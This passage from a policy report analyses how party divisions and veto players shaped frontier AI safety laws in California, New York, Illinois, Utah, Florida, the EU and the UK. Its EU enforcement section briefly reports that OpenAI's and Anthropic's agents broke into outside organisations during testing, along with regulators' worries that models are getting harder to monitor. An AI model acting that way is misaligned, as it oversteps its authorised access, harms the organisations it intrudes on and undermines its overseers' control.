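Overriding the veto would have taken 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The final bill had the votes of 30 senators, which was enough, but only 48 Assembly members, six short. If the seven Democrats who opposed it in the Assembly had voted yes, it would have had 55. The split in the legislature therefore left the bill short of the votes for an override, but this probably mattered little, because California's legislators hadn't overridden any governor for more than 40 years.

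Newsom then convened a group of experts on frontier models. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener wrote those recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored the first bill, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
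|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written protocol, with public disclosure | Published framework |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the state's emergency services office |
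| Cloud companies | Must check customers able to train a covered model | No duty |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation |

An early version of SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), before the experts had finished their report. The law firm Fisher Phillips reported final votes of 45 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. The lighter bill won three fewer votes than SB 1047 in the Assembly and one fewer in the Senate, though fewer members opposed it. Some members may have been absent only because of the late hour, since both chambers voted on a Friday night at the end of the session. Still, Wiener already had enough votes in the legislature in 2024, and dropping the audits and the release ban gained him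 Newsom's signature.

Wiener conceded much more than Newsom. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size rather than by use, yet SB 53 also applies to the largest models. He was evidently willing to single out those models if the duties were lighter.

### New York's governor rewrites a bill

The RAISE Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, passed on 12 June 2025 by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had until the end of the year to act on it.

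Instead of simply signing or vetoing a bill, a New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with its sponsors and legislative leaders, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes a second one containing the agreed changes. No rule obliges legislators to pass the second bill, but MultiState says none have dared to break an agreement. MultiState also found that Hochul had demanded such changes to about one bill in seven.

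Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's whole text with something nearly identical to SB 53, City & State New York (2025) reported. She treated this as her best offer, and the talks seemed to reach a stalemate. Legislative leaders eventually won back some stronger provisions. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. An audit requirement was also dropped during the negotiations, which industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

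Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), the bill narrowed the definition of covered developers and delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027. Enforcement will begin more than 18 months after the legislature passed the act.

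Legislators conceded all this even though both chambers had passed the original bill in June with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto (42 senators and 100 Assembly members). Voting for a bill is much easier than defying a governor of one's own party who controls the fate of many other bills, so the large majorities were a poor guide to how hard legislators would fight for the text.

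Tsebelis's distinction between a veto and control of the agenda helps explain the result. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness, existing law is at 1, the governor's ideal is 3 and the legislature's is 7. The governor will sign anything below 5. If legislators write the final text, they can get a law just under 5, but if the governor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the law will be at 3. New York's law ended up close to Hochul's draft, so her power to propose amendments probably mattered as much as her veto. Newsom had no such power, but he got a similar result by vetoing one bill and appointing the experts whose report shaped the next.

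### Why Illinois has audits

Illinois legislators used the same template as California and New York, then added a requirement that both states had considered and dropped. SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent in California or New York law, but Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described New York's law as still requiring a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. On either account, only Illinois requires annual audits.

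In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in Illinois, according to Munis (2026), and the bill OpenAI backed would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. By May both companies were testifying for SB 315. OpenAI preferred federal rules but told senators that aligned laws in three large states could create a "de facto national direction of travel".

Trade associations opposed the audits. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that no standards, method or auditor certification yet existed for auditing frontier models, so companies faced fines of up to $3 million for failing to meet a requirement they could not meet. TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also objected. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, complained that Illinois was breaking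 an understanding that the three states would follow one framework.

John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. The sponsors responded with amendments that defined who could conduct audits, protected companies' confidential information and postponed the first audits to 2028. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and the nonprofit Secure AI had contributed requests.

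The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Governing. All five opponents were Republicans. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The audit requirement survived partly because it is narrow. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published framework, not whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. That weakens NetChoice's objection, because checking whether a company kept its commitments requires less scientific agreement than judging how dangerous a model is. It also limits the audit's benefit, since, as Scott Wisor of Secure AI pointed out to Dougherty, a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky. The audit will also be easy to pass for a developer whose plan is vague.

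But a modest audit requirement could presumably have survived in New York too, if Hochul had wanted one. The clearest difference is that there is no public sign that Pritzker asked for the audits to be removed. Illinois Democrats were the least visibly divided of the three state parties, and they passed the only law with an annual audit. This fits the veto-player account, although the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic would have made the bill easier to support in any state.

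### Utah and Florida

Utah considered a similar law. HB 286, by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and would have protected whistleblowers, according to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). A House committee approved it unanimously.

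On 12 February 2026, the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to Utah HB 286, calling it "an unfixable bill", in a one-sentence memo (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). The memo contained no legal argument or request for amendments. Axios reported that officials also pressed Fiefia to abandon the bill. Days later, the House majority leader, Casey Snider, had it set aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

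The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that Governor Spencer Cox had said AI regulation "should be left to the states". His view made no difference, because a governor can only sign bills that the legislature passes. The House Speaker, Mike Schultz, told reporters that he understood the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security, PYMNTS reported. Cabrera (2026) wrote in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* that narrower bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing. Utah Republicans thus separated protecting children from regulating frontier developers, as Republicans in Congress were doing.

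In Florida, by contrast, Governor Ron DeSantis demanded a bill and the House refused to pass it. His "AI Bill of Rights" would have required parental consent for minors to use companion chatbots and restricted state contracts with some AI companies. The Senate passed it 35 to 2 on 4 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026* (2026), but it died in the House. The dispute shows how a divided Republican government handles AI, although the bill was not a frontier safety law.

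DeSantis called a special session, and the Senate passed the bill again, this time 37 to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). House leaders dismissed it within minutes of opening the session, according to the Miami Herald. Speaker Daniel Perez had said he agreed with the White House that AI regulation was a federal matter.

Perez may have had other motives. He was feuding with DeSantis, and Caputo's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) described the House under Perez as opposed to most of the governor's ideas. WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026) reported that the House also rejected DeSantis's plan to expand vaccine exemptions on the day it refused the AI bill. The AI bill might have failed even if Trump had never taken a position on it.

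Federal pressure was much less effective where Democrats governed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just after Trump's order, and Pritzker used his signing ceremony to criticise the president. The White House's influence on a state legislature therefore seems to depend on whether the state's leaders belong to the president's party and want to keep his goodwill.

### Stopped or weakened

| Bill | Division in the governing party | Result |
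|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor and some legislators against the sponsor | Veto |
| California SB 53 | Sponsor had largely accepted the governor's terms | Weaker law |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor wanted lighter duties than legislators | Weaker law |
| Illinois SB 315 | No Democrat voted against it | Law with annual audits |
| Utah HB 286 | House leaders against the sponsor | No final House vote |
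| Florida AI Bill of Rights | House Speaker against the governor and Senate | No House vote |

Divisions within a state's governing party led to a weaker law when those who could block the bill wanted some regulation, and to no law when they wanted none. Newsom and Hochul both accepted that frontier developers should have legal duties but objected to how strict those duties were, so legislators could negotiate with them. The White House called Utah's bill unfixable, and the Utah House leaders who shelved it didn't propose a lighter version.

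In two of the cases, leaders showed what they wanted before the outcome. Newsom appointed his experts before SB 53 took its final form, and the White House sent its memo before Snider set the bill aside. Otherwise, this explanation would be circular, because the only evidence of what leaders wanted would be the outcome itself.

Compared with a party united behind Wiener, the split delayed California's law by a year and left it without the audits or the ban on releasing dangerous models. But it may have made a law more likely than if the party had united behind Newsom. In both California and New York, the pressure came from legislators who wanted more than their governor did. There is little sign that Newsom would have sought a frontier law if legislators hadn't first sent him a stronger one, and Hochul made her proposal only after the RAISE Act had passed.

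The states provide less evidence on whether dissenters can pass a law with opposition votes. Democrats in California, New York and Illinois didn't need Republican votes. In Utah and Florida, leaders prevented the floor votes that would have shown whether a cross-party majority existed. The lopsided votes in Utah's committee and Florida's Senate suggest one may have.

### Other explanations

Governors' national ambitions don't predict their decisions on AI, although they are a popular explanation for them. An ambitious governor might want either the industry's money or the votes of people who distrust it. Many people expected Newsom to run for president both when he vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53. Pritzker, another possible candidate, signed the law with annual audits. DeSantis, who ran in 2024, "carved out a lane as an AI skeptic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI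 Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026).

Industry's acceptance of lighter duties explains more. Final votes in California's legislature hardly changed between the two bills, while the duties on companies shrank considerably. Andrews likewise attributed the changes in New York to pressure from the technology industry. This explanation is largely compatible with the one based on division, because companies succeeded by persuading governors who then disagreed with their own party. It fits Illinois less well, because most of the trade associations opposed the audits there and lost, though they might have won if OpenAI and Anthropic had joined them.

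Legislators may also have grown more alarmed between 2024 and 2026. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, cited an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility and alluded to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public. By 2026, Ro Khanna, one of the eight members of Congress who wrote against SB 1047, wanted criminal penalties for AI companies. In September of that year, Newsom signed two bills that outline a framework for independent audits of AI systems, two years after vetoing a bill that would have required such audits for frontier models.

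Copying between states is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that all three laws share a core template, including their definitions and thresholds. Hochul didn't have to work out her own compromise because California had already reached one that large developers could accept. The three laws are therefore closer to one California settlement, adapted twice, than to three separate tests of what a divided party does.

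But copying can't explain the audits in Illinois or the failure of HB 286 in Utah. Fiefia introduced HB 286 after California had passed SB 53, and it contained several of the same duties. It failed because Republican leaders in one chamber wouldn't bring it to a vote.

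## The European Union: the AI Act and its revision

The European Union passed a binding law on frontier models in 2024, even though more actors can obstruct legislation there than in the United States or the United Kingdom. The AI Act needed approval from the European Parliament and most member governments, some of which were coalitions whose parties disagreed about AI. The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies can adapt to many tasks.

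### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes the proposal as a set of prohibitions and a system of conformity checks adapted from EU product safety law. The proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), governments first added general-purpose AI to the Council's drafts, and Parliament then wrote Article 28b for "foundation models", the usual term at the time for large models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The article would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

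Parliament adopted its version in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. Its negotiators began talks with the Council and the Commission on the evening of the vote.

The talks nearly collapsed on 9 November, when some governments objected to any regulation of foundation models at a meeting of a Council working group and Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the Act's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%" that day.

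France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish data sheets listing their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that the three governments wanted the law to focus on AI systems and their uses rather than on the models. Companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches.

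The case for regulating uses is that the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. But a company that builds a product on someone else's model often can't test the model thoroughly or repair it. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* compares foundation models to wholesale components in telecommunications, which regulators oversee along with the services sold to the public. The comparison is stronger for catastrophic risks, since a model that can help make a biological weapon brings that ability to every product built on it.

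The three governments needed only one more state to form a blocking minority. Germany has about 19 per cent of the EU's population, France 15 per cent and Italy 13 per cent, which together is well above the 35 per cent needed to block a law. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) concluded that Parliament's approach would not get a qualified majority in the Council. But Parliament rejected the three governments' alternative.

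### France and Mistral

France was the firmest of the three. Its government wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023 that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was advising the company. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had privileged access to their governments and "tipped the scales" against strict rules.

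The timing fits that account, but the French government also had its own reasons to want a European rival to the American developers. It was defending a national company against rules it thought would help larger foreign competitors, so the dispute differs from the American one between a pro-industry faction and populists.

Negotiators settled most of the dispute over models by 7 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that under the provisional terms, the Commission would keep a list of models posing a "systemic risk". Disagreement over rules on police use of AI delayed the rest of the package, and the institutions reached a deal on 8 December after more than 37 hours of talks.

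Under the final text, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Marsha Blackburn's draft. Mistral's 2023 models were probably well below the Act's threshold.

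Parliament got binding duties, backed by fines, for the most capable models, while the three governments got lighter duties for the rest. The code of conduct that the governments had proposed in place of binding law partly survived as a code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the law.

### The German coalition

The agreement still needed the Council's approval, and Germany's three governing parties disagreed about it. The economy ministry under Robert Habeck, a Green, shared the lead with the justice ministry under Marco Buschmann of the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP). Volker Wissing, the digital minister and also a Free Democrat, wanted lighter rules. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How the German government decided not to protect people*, the interior ministry, which the Social Democrats held, sought weaker limits on biometric identification and more exemptions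 for policing and border control, despite promises in the coalition agreement.

On 29 January 2024, four days before the Council's ambassadors were due to vote, Germany's ministries still had no common position. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that the Chancellery had intervened. The Social Democrats and Greens supported the December deal, while Wissing's ministry resisted it.

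German ministers normally abstain in the Council when their parties can't agree, and an abstention counts against a proposal. Wissing could therefore deny the Act Germany's vote by blocking agreement within the coalition, without persuading his partners to oppose it.

IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* named France, Austria, Germany and Italy as the governments with reservations. Together the four had about 49 per cent of the EU's population, easily enough to block the Act. Without Germany, the remaining three had about 30 per cent and would have needed another large state or several small ones to block it.

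Wissing gave up his opposition on 30 January. The Star's *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (2024) reports that he said he had obtained improvements for small and medium-sized companies but gave no details. Bertuzzi's Euractiv report *EU* (2024) describes him as isolated among his coalition partners and says Germany's decision tipped the balance decisively against France. All 27 governments approved the text on 2 February. Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council formally adopted it in May.

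Germany came so close to abstaining that the Chancellery had to intervene, although the other opponents might not have held together even if it had abstained. The threat to abstain changed the text little. A source cited in Agence Europe's *AI Act* said there were few last-minute changes.

Germany had more influence before December. Habeck's ministry said in its statement on the vote that the obligations on general-purpose models were limited "not least due to the advocacy of the Federal Government" (BMWK, 2024). A Green-led ministry was taking credit for lighter obligations, so the FDP evidently wasn't the only part of the coalition that wanted them. The parties differed more over whether to accept the compromise than over whether to seek concessions.

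The coalition needed the FDP for its majority in the German parliament, so by Tsebelis's test the party could have vetoed the Act if it had been willing to risk bringing down the government. Wissing's retreat suggests that it was unwilling. If the whole coalition had shared his position, Germany could have joined France, Italy and Austria in blocking the Act. The split helped the law pass in that sense, though it only made approval less certain than it would have been if the coalition had united behind the December deal.

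### Why so many veto players agreed

Tsebelis's theory appears to predict that a process with this many participants will change the law very little, but no single government could veto the Act, because the Council could approve it by qualified majority. To block it, the reluctant governments had to keep at least four states together, and they lost the largest one three days before the vote.

Their paper also showed that they preferred some regulation to none. On the earlier scale of AI rules, if existing law is at 1 and France's ideal is at 2, France will accept a law below 3. The duties negotiators agreed on in December were modest enough to plausibly fall within that range.

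The Commission's power over the agenda also mattered. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, and once it had proposed this one, no opponent could block it by refusing to hold a vote, as a US House Speaker can. In 2021 the Commission hadn't planned rules for foundation models, but its proposal gave Parliament a bill to add them to. American supporters of frontier rules have often lacked a bill that was already advancing.

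The European election of June 2024 put pressure on all sides to finish, because failure would have left the Act to a new Parliament, perhaps with different priorities. The deadline probably also helped France and Germany win concessions in November, since Parliament's negotiators had little time to wait for a better offer. It explains the speed of the agreement better than the strength of the duties.

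Bargaining over the whole package was probably more important. By January 2024 a government that disliked the rules on models could reject them only by rejecting the entire Act. The gains BMWK listed for Germany included a ban on social scoring, support for small companies and a clear statement that the Act would not regulate research. Governments had also negotiated exemptions for their police. Such exchanges are a better fit for the research on coalition partners who amend each other's bills than for a model with a single scale.

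Governments may also have feared 27 sets of national rules. The Commission presented the Act as a way to keep the EU's internal market from fragmenting, and Italy's data protection authority had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. That concern is a good explanation for having an AI Act at all, but a weaker one for the duties on frontier models, because no member state was close to passing such duties of its own. Agence Europe reported that in the last weeks before the vote, France and Germany were arguing for lighter duties on the most powerful models to protect their national champions.

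### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed revising the Act through a bill known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The bill was mainly meant to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, which were due to take effect in August 2026, before the technical standards for complying with them were ready. Parliament and the Council signed the final version on 8 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records its publication on 24 July, nine days before the original start date for the high-risk rules.

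| Provision | Original date | Date after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI "nudification" tools | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
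| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The revision expanded the role of the AI Office, which supervises those models within the Commission. Under the deal described in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, the office also oversees some AI systems when the same company develops both the system and its underlying model.

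The revision therefore weakened the AI Act as a whole, at least temporarily, but left the duties on frontier models unchanged. The Commission hadn't proposed to cut those duties, so no faction had to block a cut, and deadlock doesn't explain why they survived. Negotiators could have added a cut themselves, as they added the ban on nudification after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, but the main disputes concerned other parts of the Act.

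The delay also shows that many veto players can agree to relax a law. Without the revision, the high-risk rules would have taken effect in August 2026. Parliament and the Council had both accepted later dates before their final talks began, so having many veto players did little to protect those rules.

### Two possible majorities in Parliament

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) is the largest group in the Parliament elected in 2024. It can usually form a majority either with its traditional partners, the Socialists and the liberal Renew group, or with three groups further to the right: the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), the Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN).

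According to membership figures in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the EPP and its centrist partners held 397 of 718 seats in June 2026, while the EPP and the three right-wing groups held 377. The Socialists, Renew, the Greens and the Left held only 311, so they could not easily form a majority without the EPP.

*The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (CEPS, 2026) found that the centrist alliance still held in about 85 per cent of votes, but that the EPP had used right-wing majorities to loosen rules on sustainability and deforestation and to tighten migration policy. *EU*, a Politico report (Griera and Gros, 2025), describes how the EPP prepared two plans for the sustainability vote, one to work with centrists and one to work with the far right. It eventually used the second. That alternative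 gives the EPP bargaining power even on bills it passes with the centre.

The main dispute on AI was over products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and machinery. Parliament wanted to move them to a part of the Act under which AI would be governed mainly by those laws rather than by the Act's own high-risk rules. Its position passed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Many centrists must have voted for it, but the vote was on the whole text, so it doesn't show how many of them liked that change.

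The Council resisted the move. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose Christian Democrats belong to the EPP, supported lighter rules for industrial AI. Brando Benifei, a Socialist and Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, warned that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that talks broke down at about 2 a.m. on 29 April after 12 hours.

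The participants disagreed about who was responsible. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* accused the EPP and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen of using a far-right majority to stall the talks on orders from Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The press release is partisan and gives no direct evidence of such orders. Arba Kokalari, the EPP's negotiator, said that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate to simplify the Act and that the Council needed to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy.

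Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. It removed overlapping rules for machinery, one of the twelve areas of product law in dispute, but apparently not for the other eleven. Germany had hoped for more but decided to support the deal, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026).

The final vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's breakdown shows that the EPP relied on votes from the centre and that most of the right abstained.

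| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| ESN | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

If all 135 abstainers from the three right-wing groups had voted no, the bill would still have passed by 423 to 192. Parliament had voted 468 to 135 against the Patriots' motion to reject the agreement. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that ECR's Piotr Müller said his group would abstain because the bill did not go far enough.

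National divisions also cut across the groups. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained, including much of the French delegations in Renew and the Socialists (Szczepanski, *AI Omnibus*, 2026). Among German members, 66 of 90 voted for the bill.

The EPP's option of allying with parties to its right may have helped secure the exemption for machinery, though pressure from Germany could have produced it anyway. That option didn't get the EPP the wider change it wanted. A right-wing majority in Parliament can't pass a law without the Council. The August deadline also weakened any threat to walk away from talks, because without a deal European companies would have faced the rules the EPP wanted to postpone.

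### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained its full powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve.

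The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the voluntary code of practice, but Meta had not.

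The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models posing systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents.

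By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into outside organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also described an open letter urging the European Council to ensure full enforcement, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the strictest duties depended on what developers declared about themselves.

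The investigation may depend on the Act's exemption for research, which governments wrote into it. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts the testing of unreleased models beyond the Commission's reach, and both companies' incidents occurred during tests. In 2024 BMWK listed the exclusion of research and development among the achievements of the negotiations. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can do little about dangerous behaviour in a developer's own tests until the model goes on sale. Removing the exemption would require a new proposal that both Parliament and the Council accept.

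## The United Kingdom: a large majority and a delayed frontier AI bill

The United Kingdom had no frontier AI safety law by early December 2026, even though a British government with a large majority needs almost nobody else's consent to change the law. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, so more than 80 Labour members would have had to vote with a united opposition to defeat the government. Ministers also control most of the Commons timetable, so they could have introduced a bill whenever they chose.

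### The promise and the delays

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, was more cautious. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers, and ministers didn't list an AI bill for the session.

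Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, wanted a fairly modest law. It would put voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and make frontier developers release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited reports that the bill would make companies' existing safety commitments legally binding. The bill would also have given the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, more independence from ministers.

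In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate the following year. By February 2025 the bill had slipped again. Ministers said they were still refining it, while press reports attributed the delay to their reluctance to diverge from the Trump administration. In June they postponed it to the next parliamentary session to prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* later reported that no draft had appeared and officials said the UK already regulated AI and must avoid hindering innovation. A new session began in 2026, again without a frontier AI bill.

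By July 2026 Andy Burnham had become prime minister and disbanded the technology department, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Jonathan Reynolds is now business secretary, and his department covers innovation and science. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has a seat in cabinet and works from both that department and the Cabinet Office.

Narayan said in the autumn that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his claim that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without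 a licence, but the infringement is unlikely to be a crime. A British ban on training would also have little effect on models trained in the United States or China, which are the ones British companies and public bodies use.

On 12 October Narayan sounded more open to a law. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but said the government wouldn't rely on law alone. But on 6 December Reynolds told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that the UK might lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him rejecting the idea that ministers could "pass a law and these risks will go away".

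The government's main plan is international. Burnham wants to use the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to develop a global code on AI in 2027. At home, Lord Vallance chairs an AI taskforce that reports to the prime minister.

### Labour's camps

Ministers who put growth and investment first have had the most influence. In a January 2025 letter, Kyle (2025) presented the government's AI plan as a way to speed up growth, although he enclosed an international report on AI safety. When MPs debated AI safety that December, Narayan's reply highlighted new "AI growth zones" in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025).

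The safety camp is strongest on the back benches and in the Lords. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees Reynolds's department and has seven Labour members out of 11. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models for testing, require incident reports or halt a model's deployment. It suggested that a legal duty on developers to prevent harm might be necessary, alongside narrower rules and an international convention.

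The committee can embarrass ministers, but it can't make them introduce a bill. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that peers called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, but they couldn't make ministers introduce a bill either. Constantin notes that the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, wanted testing before release to become normal practice.

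Musicians, writers and other creative workers have mostly campaigned about copyright. In a June debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer who wanted AI legislation complained that companies were using creative work "unremunerated, unrespected and unconsented to". Trade unions have focused on employment. The Trades Union Congress published a draft AI bill in April 2024 that dealt with decisions about workers, such as hiring and dismissal.

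Only the safety camp has made duties on frontier AI developers its main demand. A frontier law would require a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to disclose the result. The creative industries and the unions could get what they want without such a test. A copyright law, for example, might require a developer to disclose the books it used to train a model.

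### Copyright in the House of Lords

The fight over the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025 is the best British test of what dissenters can do about AI. The bill covered matters such as digital identity checks and data sharing, while ministers were separately consulting on a plan to let developers train models on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, used the bill to oppose that plan.

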